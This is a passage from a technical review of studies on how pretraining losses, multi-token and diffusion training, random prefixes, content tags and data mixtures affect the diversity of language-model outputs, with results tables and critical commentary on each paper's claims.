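| 20 billion, mid-training | 63.1 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 67.1 |

At 1 billion parameters, the best and worst loss functions differ by only 0.6 points. After pretraining, the flatter loss beats the sharper one at three of the five sizes. After mid-training, the sharper loss beats the flatter one at all three sizes, but ordinary cross-entropy beats both losses at 4 and 10 billion parameters. The only large gap is at 20 billion parameters after mid-training, where every modified loss beats cross-entropy and the near-miss reward, which is meant to preserve alternatives, does best.

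The evidence for the sharper loss is stronger on other tasks. After mid-training, it beat the flatter loss on programming at all three model sizes, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. After pretraining, its average score across all 19 benchmarks was 0.1 points below cross-entropy's at 1 billion parameters and 0.5 to 0.8 points above it at the larger sizes. This fits the researchers' view that precision helps bigger models more, but the gains are small and most of the benchmarks measure knowledge or reasoning with a single answer.

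### After reinforcement learning

The final stage was 1,000 steps of RL on mathematics, using GRPO with no KL penalty. The table shows average results on six sets of competition and textbook problems, with one attempt per problem and with 64.

| Loss | 4 billion, one | 4 billion, 64 | 10 billion, one | 10 billion, 64 | 20 billion, one | 20 billion, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.5 | 51.0 | 14.4 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 65.6 |
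| Sharper | 21.3 | 50.4 | 16.2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 67.5 |
| Flatter | 21.4 | 50.1 | 14.5 | 49.6 | 32.4 | 68.0 |
| Tail penalty | 21.3 | 51.2 | 16.5 | 49.9 | 36.0 | 67.6 |
| Near-miss reward | 21.2 | 50.3 | 14.7 | 49.4 | 34.1 | 64.6 |

With a single attempt, the sharper loss and the tail penalty give the best accuracy at 10 and 20 billion parameters, while all four modified losses perform almost equally at 4 billion. With 64 attempts, no loss is consistently best. At 20 billion, the flatter loss gives the worst accuracy with one attempt and the best with 64, as one would expect from a model whose attempts are less reliable but more varied.

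In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the sharper loss had a consistent advantage over the flatter one on single attempts but not on pass@64. They evaluated each model every 100 steps, which gives 30 comparisons between the two losses across the three model sizes. The sharper loss was ahead in 28 of them on single attempts and in 15 on pass@64. Checkpoints from one training run are not independent, so the 28 is weaker evidence than it looks. These results don't support the paper's claim that the sharper loss beat the flatter one on every measure in the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models.

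Majority voting over 128 answers removes most of the sharper loss's advantage over cross-entropy too. After RL, the sharper loss led by 0.6 points at 4 billion parameters and 0.1 at 10 billion, and trailed by 0.7 at 20 billion. The tail penalty keeps more of its advantage. It trailed cross-entropy by 0.5 points at 4 billion but led by 1.4 at 10 billion and 1.8 at 20 billion. Removing implausible tokens may therefore help more than raising confidence in the true one.

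The results list one run for each loss and model size, with no error bars, and scores vary considerably during a run. For example, pass@64 for the 4-billion-parameter model with cross-entropy fell from 50.4 to 48.4 between steps 300 and 400. Differences of a point or two between losses therefore mean little. At 20 billion parameters, some rows for individual benchmarks repeat the 10-billion model's numbers, so only the averages are usable.

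### Why the flatter models lost their entropy

Surprisingly, models pretrained with the loss that produces flatter distributions started RL with higher entropy but lost it rapidly in the early steps. Their answers became much shorter at the same time, and they started to reason at length only later. Starting with a more spread-out distribution therefore didn't preserve diversity during RL.

One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues sampled from every model at temperature 1 during RL. A flatter model picks unlikely tokens more often at that temperature, and a single bad token can ruin a long calculation, so the quickest way to increase reward is to sharpen the whole distribution. If so, sampling from the flatter model at a lower temperature during RL might have prevented much of the collapse. Wu and colleagues didn't vary the temperature, so their experiment doesn't show whether the flatter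 model is a bad starting point for RL or just a poor match for temperature 1.

They also write that the sharper loss "does not lead to a collapse in output diversity", because pass@k stays high. But pass@k does not always reflect differences in variety. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath (2026) compared GSM8K answers from models after different kinds of post-training. The correct solutions of the model trained with GRPO had 15% less lexical diversity, even after allowing for length, yet neither pass@8 nor pass@32 was consistently higher for one model.

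None of the benchmarks involves stories, opinions or ideas, where many answers are good and low diversity is most noticeable. The models also had no supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning, so they weren't ordinary assistants. In fine-tuning, Klypa and Cherednichenko found that a loss which discourages overconfidence made open-ended answers considerably more varied but somewhat lower in quality. The two results are compatible, because a flatter distribution could hurt long calculations and help stories. For output diversity, the experiment by Wu and colleagues mainly shows that developers can change a base model's entropy through its loss without raising perplexity much. It is unknown how much of that change readers would notice in the finished model's stories.

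### Toy tasks that require planning

Wu and colleagues change how much each token counts, but their models still learn to predict one token at a time. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that learning this way limits variety when a good answer depends on a plan. Their example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

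They built four artificial tasks with this structure, in which a program can check every output.

- In sibling discovery, a hidden graph has 5 parents with 500 children each. The model sees examples that name two children and then their shared parent, and has to produce new ones.
- Triangle discovery uses a graph of 999 points. The model learns from single links and from some of the triangles, and has to find other triangles.
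- Circle construction asks for a shuffled list of links between nine points that would form a circle if put in order.
- Line construction is the same, except that the links form a line.

The graphs never appear in the prompt, so in the first two tasks the model has to learn the links from its training examples and recall them.

Next-token training works poorly on siblings because the parent comes last. By the time the model predicts the parent, it has already seen both children, so it can learn to infer the parent from them and never learn to choose a parent first. It then has to learn which child can follow which, and there are about 1.25 million such pairs. A model that chose the parent first would need to learn only the 2,500 links between parents and children. The 50,000 training examples are plenty for learning the links but cover only about 4% of the pairs.

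This argument concerns how much data a model needs, not what it can represent. The theory of cross-entropy implies that a next-token model could produce every sibling pair with the right probability, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect its disadvantage to shrink with enough data. Next-token training did better when they put the parent first in the training examples, which supports the explanation. It still fell well short of multi-token training on the original order, so token order isn't the whole problem.

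### What the creativity score counts

The researchers score a set $T$ of generated outputs by the share that are coherent, absent from the training data and different from each other:

$$\mathrm{score}(T)=\frac{\text{number of different outputs in } T \text{ that are coherent and new}}{|T|}$$

The experiment with the larger model used 1,024 outputs. In the circle and line tasks, two outputs with the same arrangement count as duplicates even if they use different points, much as two stories with the same plot are alike even if the characters have different names.

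*Multiple Token Divergence* (2025), which reuses the tasks, splits the score into three factors: the share of outputs that are valid, the share of valid outputs that are unique, and the share of unique valid outputs that are new. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, three of eight sibling outputs are incoherent, two copy the training data, one duplicates another output and two are good. The three factors are therefore 5/8, 4/5 and 2/4, and their product is the score, 0.25.

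Only the uniqueness factor corresponds to output diversity, so a model can raise its score by making fewer mistakes or copying less from its training data, without producing more varied outputs.

### Multi-token and diffusion training

Teacherless training is one of two alternatives that Nagarajan and colleagues tested. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from all the earlier tokens. Teacherless training replaces the earlier part of the answer with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict every position from the prompt alone. This removes the shortcut, because the two siblings are no longer in the input when the model predicts their parent. The researchers combined this loss with the ordinary next-token loss, and after training the model generated text one token at a time as usual.

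A discrete diffusion model learns to restore masked tokens in its training examples. To write, it starts from a fully masked sequence and fills it in over 128 steps, so it can fill in a joke's punchline before the words that precede it.

| Model | Starting point | Result against next-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Pretrained, then fine-tuned on each task | Teacherless training raised the score on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks |
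| GPT-2, 86 million | Not specified | Teacherless training gave small gains or none |
| SEDD diffusion model, 90 million | Not specified | Up to five times the score of the GPT-2 model |

Gemma had already been through ordinary next-token pretraining, so the 2-billion-parameter result is about fine-tuning. Nagarajan and colleagues don't say whether training for the two small models began from random weights. They found similar results for diffusion with models of about 400 million parameters. The comparison between GPT-2 and the diffusion model changes the type of model as well as the loss.

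The fivefold gain seems to come more from reduced copying than from greater diversity. Models with next-token training usually scored badly because they copied training examples, rather than because they wrote nonsense or repeated themselves, and multi-token training greatly reduced the copying. For the GPT-2 model on sibling discovery, next-token training produced more unique coherent outputs than teacherless training throughout the run. However, next-token training's creativity score peaked early and then declined as more of those outputs came from the training data, while the teacherless score kept rising and overtook it after 20,000 steps.

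When each method is measured at its own best checkpoint, teacherless training also produces more variety, but its best checkpoint comes at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. The experiment is good evidence that looking ahead helps a model produce new combinations when training data is limited, but weaker evidence that ordinary pretraining makes repeated answers more alike.

### Random prefixes

The same paper's result on seed-conditioning bears more directly on output diversity. In this method, every training example begins with its own meaningless string, such as ten random capital letters. At test time, the model continues from new random strings.

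Greedy decoding can produce only one output for a fixed prompt, but with a new random prefix each time, it produced many different, valid and original outputs. Longer prefixes worked better than shorter ones. The prefixes were unrelated to the examples they came with, so the model must have learned to turn arbitrary letters into meaningful choices. Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't yet understand why the prefixes work.

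Without random prefixes, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored close to zero even with ordinary temperature sampling. Its outputs were often coherent, but it kept repeating the same one. Random prefixes fixed this under both next-token and multi-token training. The main comparison between the two objectives used random prefixes for both, so the nearly fivefold gain comes on top of this effect and may not hold without the prefixes. Unlike multi-token training, the prefixes raised the GPT-2 model's score by making its outputs more varied and did little to reduce copying.

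Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a random prefix lets the model commit to one plan at the start, instead of having to combine all possible plans into a single distribution over first tokens. A simpler explanation for some of the small-model results is that the software, by default, sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens. This is a severe limit when hundreds of children are equally good choices, but different prefixes can bring different tokens into the top 50. Without this limit, prefixes no longer gave the GPT-2 model an advantage on the two discovery tasks. The limit can't explain the results for Gemma, which ran without it, or for the construction tasks, whose vocabularies have fewer than 50 tokens.

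Random prefixes have so far helped less on ordinary language. They made no difference to the variety of summaries from GPT-2 models fine-tuned to summarize news articles, perhaps because a good summary leaves the model few choices. They also made no difference to the diffusion model on sibling discovery.

A random token can affect even a model that never trained with one. *Moir* (2026) had OLMo-2-7B-Instruct generate text from an empty prompt, and over 52% of the outputs began with the same marker for the assistant's turn. After one random token, the most common first token appeared in only 0.66% of outputs. This shows that a prefix can easily change how a model usually begins, but a random token also changes what the text is about, so the test doesn't show that answers to a real question would become more varied and stay relevant. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) applies the idea to real questions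 as a sampling method, without changing training, by prompting current models to write a random string first and base their choices on it.

### Larger tests and related objectives

Nagarajan and colleagues made a first attempt to test multi-token training on real text, using the same news summaries. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes, sampled five summaries of each of 250 articles and measured the overlap in wording with self-BLEU. Good summaries of one article tend to be alike, so the researchers compared models at equal quality. The gains in diversity were far less than fivefold and depended on model size. On one-sentence summaries, only the larger models were slightly more varied after multi-token training. On longer summaries, only the two middle sizes were more varied.

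Developers have adopted multi-token prediction for reasons other than diversity. According to *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026), it is now a common part of pretraining because it improves accuracy and speeds up generation by letting the model draft several tokens and then check them. The usual form adds outputs that predict later tokens, whereas teacherless training hides the earlier part of the answer.

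Teoh splits the update from these extra outputs into two parts. One pulls each extra prediction towards the model's own next-token distribution. The other is mostly noise and interferes with learning, more so in larger models. Removing this second part improved perplexity, drafting speed and accuracy in models from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

These gains don't measure variety, and the correction may weaken the planning argument. If the useful part of the training signal mainly makes the extra outputs agree with the next-token predictions, it may not push the model to plan a whole answer the way teacherless training does. Researchers could test whether multi-token prediction affects variety by repeatedly sampling stories from models that differ only in whether they were pretrained with it.

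For diffusion models, *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) tests a change similar to seed-conditioning. It adds noise to the prompt during some of the training, so that the model relies less on the exact prompt. On small puzzles with several solutions, models trained this way covered more of the solutions than models trained only on clean prompts, which collapsed towards fewer. Results in natural language were mixed, with improvements on modest summarization datasets and no difference in open-ended dialogue. Nagarajan and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with clear gains on toy tasks that shrank or vanished on ordinary text.

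Adding a loss term that penalizes similar outputs can reduce accuracy or fail to increase diversity. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) tested this approach in a small puzzle-solving network, which is not a language model. A penalty on similar solution paths made the paths less alike, but accuracy fell from 86.3% to 48.2% because the network found worse solutions instead of different good ones. In another attempt, three output modules that shared most of the network became identical within 1,000 steps, despite a bonus for differing from one another.

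## An experiment that labels pretraining documents by content

Springer and colleagues kept the next-token loss but put short content tags before each passage of pretraining text. Their finished models write their own tags before each answer, as a kind of plan. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the largest of these models wrote stories almost as varied as those of an ordinary base model. Unlike the tests of modified losses, this experiment measured open-ended answers, so it is better evidence that a pretraining choice can affect the variety of a fine-tuned model's output. But the method also changes fine-tuning and sampling, so pretraining probably accounts for only part of the gain.

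### What a text says and how it says it

The method, annotation-anchored training, starts from a split between content and wording. If $z$ stands for the content and $y$ for the finished text, the probability of a text in the pretraining corpus is

$$P(y)=\int R(z)\,Q(y\mid z)\,dz$$

$R(z)$ is the distribution of content, such as topics, settings and characters, and $Q(y\mid z)$ is the distribution of wordings for a given content. The integral sums over every content the text could express.

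The fine-tuning examples have their own distributions of content, $R^*(z\mid x)$, and wording, $Q^*(y\mid x,z)$, which also depend on the prompt $x$. Ordinary SFT trains the model to copy both. Springer and colleagues want the model to learn how an assistant writes without also adopting the narrow range of content in the examples. Their target combines the content of pretraining with the wording of fine-tuning:

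$$P_R^*(y\mid x)=\int R(z\mid x)\,Q^*(y\mid x,z)\,dz$$

Suppose that 70% of the stories in the pretraining corpus are set in a lighthouse, 20% in a village and 10% in a station, while the shares in the fine-tuning examples are 96%, 3% and 1%. The effective number of settings is 2.2 in the pretraining corpus and 1.2 for a model that fits the fine-tuning examples perfectly. The target keeps the effective number at 2.2 while matching the style of the fine-tuning examples.

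The entropy of whole texts would barely register this difference. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, a study that also separates content from wording, use the identity

$$H(y)=H(z)+H(y\mid z)-H(z\mid y)$$

The last term is zero if a reader can always tell the content from the text. If each setting has 1,000 equally likely wordings, $H(y\mid z)$ is 6.91 nats. The total is then 7.71 nats with the pretraining settings and 7.10 with the fine-tuning settings, a drop of only 8%, although the effective number of settings falls by almost half.

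### Tags in pretraining, fine-tuning and sampling

For pretraining, Springer and colleagues split each document at blank lines and had an AI model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, write tags for each chunk. In one chunk, a Mrs. Sinclair tells the Britts that she and someone called Whyn must leave for the city, where she has work to do. It has these tags:

| Tag | Value |
|---|---|
| Topic | family relationships |
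| Domain | literature |
| Action | departure |
| Entities | Mrs. Sinclair; Whyn; Britts |

The model trains on a sequence of passages, each preceded by its tags. It learns to predict the tags as well as the text, so it learns what content is likely to follow the previous passage. After training, the user's prompt takes the place of that previous passage.

In fine-tuning, each example contains a prompt, tags for the answer and the answer itself, but only the tokens of the answer count in the loss:

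$$L=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})$$

The model learns to write answers that fit the tags, but the loss doesn't directly train it to favor the tags of the fine-tuning examples. In 0.3% of examples, the loss also includes the names of the tags, but not their values, to keep the format stable. Training on the answers can still change which tags the model writes, because the same weights produce both.

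Given a prompt, the model samples tags and then writes an answer that matches them. The evaluation keeps only the answer. The variety comes from ordinary sampling of the tags, whereas seed-conditioning supplies random text from outside the model.

Springer and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters on 12, 20 and 50 billion tokens, respectively, of web pages, forum posts, books and other text. At each size, the ordinary and tagged models used the same number of tokens and the same training compute. The tags took up some of those tokens, so the tagged models trained on less of the original text. The researchers then fine-tuned every model with one pass through the 939,344 examples in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set.

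The main test was the same "Once upon a time" task that Springer and colleagues gave to released models, scored by the entropy of the story labels. The other three benchmarks used prompts from *NoveltyBench*, WildChat (a collection of real chats) and *Artificial Hivemind*, and were scored by mean embedding distance.

### Story diversity at three model sizes

The table gives story entropy at temperature 1.

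| Model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Tagged base model | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Ordinary model after SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Tagged model after SFT | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the gap closed | 73% | 56% | 85% |

At 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary SFT lowered the entropy by 1.68, from 8.56 to 6.88. The tagged model had an entropy of 8.30, which recovers 85% of that loss. The remaining loss of 0.26 is the basis for the paper's headline figure of six times less collapse. At 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, the loss is 3.7 and 2.3 times smaller than with ordinary SFT. The table covers only three sizes, and the reduction is smallest at the middle one, so it doesn't show that the method works better as models grow.

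Because entropy is logarithmic, the recovery looks more complete in entropy than in the effective number of labels. If the scores are in bits, the unit Springer and colleagues use for another dataset, the 2.5-billion-parameter models have about 377 effective labels per attribute before SFT, 118 after ordinary SFT and 315 with the full method. By that count, the full method recovers 76% of the loss from ordinary SFT.

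Tagging may also reduce output diversity during pretraining. The tagged base model was less varied than the ordinary one at 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, but more varied at 0.6 billion. At 2.5 billion, the tagged model had nearly the same entropy before and after SFT (8.27 and 8.30), so the whole remaining gap to the ordinary base model was present before SFT.

On the other three benchmarks, the tagged models gave more varied answers than the ordinary ones at every size. On *NoveltyBench* and WildChat, the tagged models' diversity also rose with size. Released Qwen and Llama chatbots show the opposite trend, though over a much wider range of sizes.

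One story from an ordinary model is about a girl named Alice with a tiny cottage and a heart "as vast as the ocean". A tagged model first wrote tags for Baghdad and a person called Mir Hussein, then a story about a young woman called Amira. This story is less conventional but also muddled, since it introduces Amira and a stranger, then gives their names as Mir Hussein and Abbey. Springer and colleagues report that tagged models produced much more varied output than ordinary ones at the same judged quality, so such confusion probably doesn't explain the whole gain in diversity.

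Accuracy on standard tests hardly changed.

| Test and model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine knowledge and reasoning tasks, ordinary | 53.1% | 57.7% | 62.4% |
| Nine knowledge and reasoning tasks, tagged | 54.5% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| GSM8K, ordinary | 11.3% | 19.4% | 35.4% |
| GSM8K, tagged | 10.8% | 18.9% | 36.4% |

But the near-tie on the nine tasks at 2.5 billion parameters depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The tagged model scored 8.3 points higher on BoolQ but lower on seven of the other eight tasks. BoolQ looks noisy here, since the ordinary model did worse on it at 2.5 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Without BoolQ, the tagged model averages 61.8% and the ordinary model 63.1%. A small loss of accuracy would not be surprising, because the tagged model was trained on less text.

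### Which part of the method matters

To test whether tagged pretraining was necessary, Springer and colleagues added the tags only when fine-tuning the ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model. The fine-tuned model's story entropy was 7.06, compared with 6.64 after ordinary SFT and 7.67 with the full method. Tagging only in fine-tuning therefore produced 41% of the full method's gain over ordinary SFT (0.42 of 1.03).

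The other 59% does not isolate what pretraining contributes, because the test changed both the base model and the fine-tuning loss. It used an ordinary base model, which had never seen the tags, and counted the tags in the loss because the model would otherwise have had almost no chance to learn to write them. But counting them also trains the model to copy the content of the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning a tagged base model with the tags also counted in the loss would separate the two effects.

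Springer and colleagues write that diversity without tagged pretraining "remains close to standard SFT across model sizes", but they give a figure only for the 1-billion-parameter model, where diversity is substantially higher than with standard SFT. Their conclusion that post-training alone can't recover the effect is still reasonable for the part of the gain that appears only with tagged pretraining.

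In another test, the fully trained models had to answer without writing tags first. This removed the benefit at the two smaller sizes and most of it at the largest.

| Answers after SFT | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Tagged model, no tags before the answer | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
| Tagged model, with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

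Tagged pretraining therefore gives a model more varied plans, but its answers become more varied only when it writes a plan down first. The test is somewhat unfair to the tagged models, because every answer in their fine-tuning data came after tags. Even so, a developer who adopted tagged pretraining and then hid or skipped the tags to save time could end up with an assistant that repeats itself as much as any other.

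### How closely a model fits its examples

Springer and colleagues varied the model size, the training settings and the number of fine-tuning examples. Throughout, models that fit the examples more closely wrote less varied stories, as expected if narrow example answers make a model narrow. Models fine-tuned on more examples also wrote less varied stories. With tags, closer fit and more examples both went with more variety instead. Larger models fit their examples more closely, which could also help explain why larger chatbots repeat themselves more.

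This is only a correlation, because a setting that improves the fit may also affect diversity in other ways. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test on SimpleStories, a set of 2 million short stories written by GPT-4o-mini and labeled by topic and persona (the sort of person telling the story). They made training sets of about 200,000 stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics (2.32, 3.81 or 5.58 bits of entropy). They did the same with 8, 12 and 23 personas, then fine-tuned ordinary and tagged 2.5-billion-parameter models on each set.

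The ordinary models that trained on fewer topics or personas also wrote stories with fewer of them. The range of topics affected the tagged models much less, and the range of personas hardly affected them. Because the training sets were the same size and came from the same source, these results are good evidence that narrow examples cause narrow output. Skobelev and colleagues likewise found that SFT moves a model's variety towards that of its examples.

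The tagged models' independence from the fine-tuning examples can be a disadvantage. A developer who fine-tunes only on garden stories may want a model that writes only garden stories, and the method cannot distinguish an intended restriction from an accidental one.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, put more of the blame on pretraining. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The model still had a favourite image for four of the five topics. They then added one metaphor for each topic and drew 100 samples per topic:

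- When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of samples.
- When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%.
- When it used an unlikely food, such as a sandwich for time, the food didn't catch on. Time was still a river in 48% of samples.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their follow-up contradicts the strict version of this claim, because the model learned the food metaphor for time after training on five to seven copies of it. The conflict with Springer and colleagues therefore comes mostly from the amount of data. A few examples bring out preferences the base model already has, while 200,000 stories can replace them.

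The result also suggests that tags can preserve only the range of content that is plausible under the base model for a given prompt. If pretraining has made the river by far the most likely image for time, a model that samples its tags faithfully will still write mostly about rivers.

### Earlier uses of labels in pretraining

Researchers had added labels to pretraining text before, mainly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the names out so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average accuracy of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Short topics written by an AI model worked about as well as website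 names. So did random strings that stood for the websites, which suggests that the labels help by showing which documents belong together.

Gao and colleagues excluded the labels from the pretraining loss, so their model learned to use labels but not to write them. Springer and colleagues included them because a model has to write its own labels for them to add variety. In early tests, Gao and colleagues found that including the labels slightly lowered accuracy, so this may be another small drawback of the tagged models. They measured accuracy and how well labels could steer the model, but they didn't measure output diversity or study post-training.

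Later results on efficiency are mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) failed to reproduce the gain from this schedule. In its own version, full web addresses sped up training. Topic and format labels from a fixed list did not, but they helped steer the output. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then found that detailed labels, written freely by an AI model, raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 47.3%, while labels from the fixed list left it unchanged. Springer and colleagues' tags are also detailed and freely written.

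A model can also come to depend on its labels. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings from artificial grammars, with labels that showed which rules had produced each string. They left the labels off half of the training strings and all of the test strings. With the first five tokens as a prompt, a model that had never seen labels completed 81% of strings correctly, but one trained with complete labels got none right. With 25 tokens, both got more than 80% right. Because it had labels in training, the second model apparently hadn't learned to work out the rules from a few tokens. A similar problem may have hurt the tagged story models when they had to skip their tags, since "Once upon a time" also gives very little information about what should follow.

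Developers have already used labels to train large released models. *Step 3.5 Flash*, a 2026 report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes putting strings before each training example that give its type, language, domain and source, in order to improve data efficiency and speed up training. The developers first counted these strings in the loss and later stopped. *KoCo* (2026) continues the training of a model from Gao and colleagues with a new kind of label and compares accuracy. *MAPLE* (2026) adds web addresses, countries and continents to news articles to improve answers to questions about particular places. These papers aim to improve accuracy and efficiency, not variety across repeated answers.

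### Preference tuning, reinforcement learning and scale

Springer and colleagues stopped after SFT, so they didn't test whether the variety would last through preference tuning or reinforcement learning (RL). Rewarding an answer in RL would normally also make the tags before it more likely, and the model could settle on a few high-scoring plans. Developers could leave the tags out of the RL update, as Springer and colleagues did in fine-tuning, but the range of tags might still shrink because the same weights produce both tags and answers.

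Two related methods show that labels can remain useful through later training, which gives some reason for optimism about tagged pretraining. Ahmed and colleagues added keywords to the answers in a preference dataset and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them, first with SFT and then with DPO. At every level of diversity, its answers earned a higher reward than those of a model trained without keywords. Its answers were also less often incoherent, but they scored higher on five measures of toxicity, so a wider range of answers can include content that developers want to remove. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trains models with a different prefix for each way of solving a problem. After RL, models with and without prefixes had the same pass@1, but those with prefixes had higher pass@k from $k=2$ onwards. Both methods add labels after ordinary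 pretraining, so neither shows that labels added during pretraining would remain useful.

The models are also small by current standards and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 800 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Tagging the corpus took about three days on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. The tagging time matters less for bigger models, because pretraining on each token takes more compute as model size grows, while tagging it takes the same amount.

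The same Qwen model wrote the tags, labelled the stories for the diversity score and rated their quality. Its tags cover some of the attributes it later labels, such as location and characters, so the diversity score may favour the tagged models. As a check, Springer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter models.

| Temperature | Ordinary model after SFT | Tagged model after SFT | Difference |
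|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.07 | 7.13 | 2.06 |
| 0.9 | 6.88 | 8.36 | 1.48 |
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 8.10 | 0.71 |
| 1.1 | 6.41 | 6.80 | 0.39 |

The tagged model was more varied at every temperature, so the effect doesn't depend on one judge, though its size varies with the judge. At temperature 1, the difference was half the 1.42 that the Qwen judge found. The 85% figure comes from the Qwen judge alone and can't be recalculated from this check, which has no score for the base model.

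No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. *Gacha Decoding* adapts the eight-attribute story measure but doesn't train models with tags. It argues that a model that samples its own plans still depends on the spread of its token probabilities, which post-training tends to reduce. Leaving the tags out of the fine-tuning loss is meant to prevent that reduction, and in the 2.5-billion-parameter model it seems to have done so through the SFT stage.

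## Experiments and reports on the make-up of the training data

Two sets of controlled experiments changed which documents were in the training data, rather than tagging them. In both, the mix of data affected which kind of answer remained after reinforcement learning (RL). Studies of synthetic text, which models write for use as training data, involve much larger corpora, but most measure accuracy rather than output diversity.

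### Competing solution formats

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text. Nearly every mixture contained the same two collections of general mathematical documents. To these they added one or more of three sets of problems with solutions, each in a format that a program can recognize:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems. GPT-3.5 wrote each solution as a Python function that always has the same name.
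- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, with Python code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, with solutions in ordinary language.

They then applied RL directly to the base models, using GSM8K questions and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the smaller model trained on all three sets, the TinyGSM format became dominant within one pass through the questions, while accuracy was rising fastest. The table shows which format dominated after RL in this and other runs.

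| Parameters | Problem sets in pretraining | Main format after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion | All three | Ordinary language |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | Ordinary language |
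| 1 billion | TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |

Zhao and colleagues counted formats across all the test questions, which doesn't usually measure output diversity. But if nearly every answer has the same format, repeated answers to one question must share it too. This is a loss of variety in format but not necessarily in method, since two Python functions with the same name can still solve a problem in different ways. In the first run, pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of RL, while the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose by about 5%.

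In most of the smaller models, the format that dominated after RL was the one in which the base model had been most accurate, even if another was more common. With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in the training data, the base model used that dataset's format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's for 28%, yet TinyGSM's format dominated after RL. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and the answers in TinyGSM's format were still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format dominated and final accuracy was lower. The same reversal occurred with a second RL algorithm, GRPO, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one RL run. A change in the corpus can therefore change which format dominates after RL even when it barely affects the base model's mix of formats.

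In the larger models, a format's accuracy before RL was a weaker predictor of whether it would become dominant. Before RL, the larger model trained on all three sets used ordinary language least often and was more accurate in the TinyGSM format, but ordinary language became dominant during RL. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to solve problems in ordinary language. If so, how much a model's accuracy in a format can improve during RL may matter more than its accuracy at the start.

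The RL objective doesn't require one format to replace the other almost completely, because the best policy under a weak KL penalty keeps the starting model's ratios among correct answers. If the model that started with 62% OpenMathInstruct1 answers and 28% TinyGSM answers were three times as likely to be correct when using TinyGSM, the best policy would use TinyGSM for about 58% of answers and OpenMathInstruct1 for about 42%, ignoring differences between questions. In the experiment, the OpenMathInstruct1 format nearly disappeared. One possible reason is that the same weights produce the answers to every question, so a format that earns more reward on most questions can spread to the rest.

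Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some ordinary-language answers in the smaller model trained on all three sets. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same, and pass@64 no longer fell. With GRPO, however, TinyGSM-style answers still became dominant at the higher weight. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original base model on correct samples, caused only a mild shift towards one format but consistently gave lower accuracy.

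A format can also be useful in pretraining even if RL later removes it from the answers. After RL, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on both TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 wrote its answers in ordinary language, but it was more accurate on GSM8K than models trained on only one of the two datasets.

### When the best kind of answer is rare

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) varied the share of long worked solutions in artificial data. The main task is to decide whether a string of bits, usually 50 bits long, contains an odd or even number of ones. Long solutions give the running result after each bit, and short ones give only the final result.

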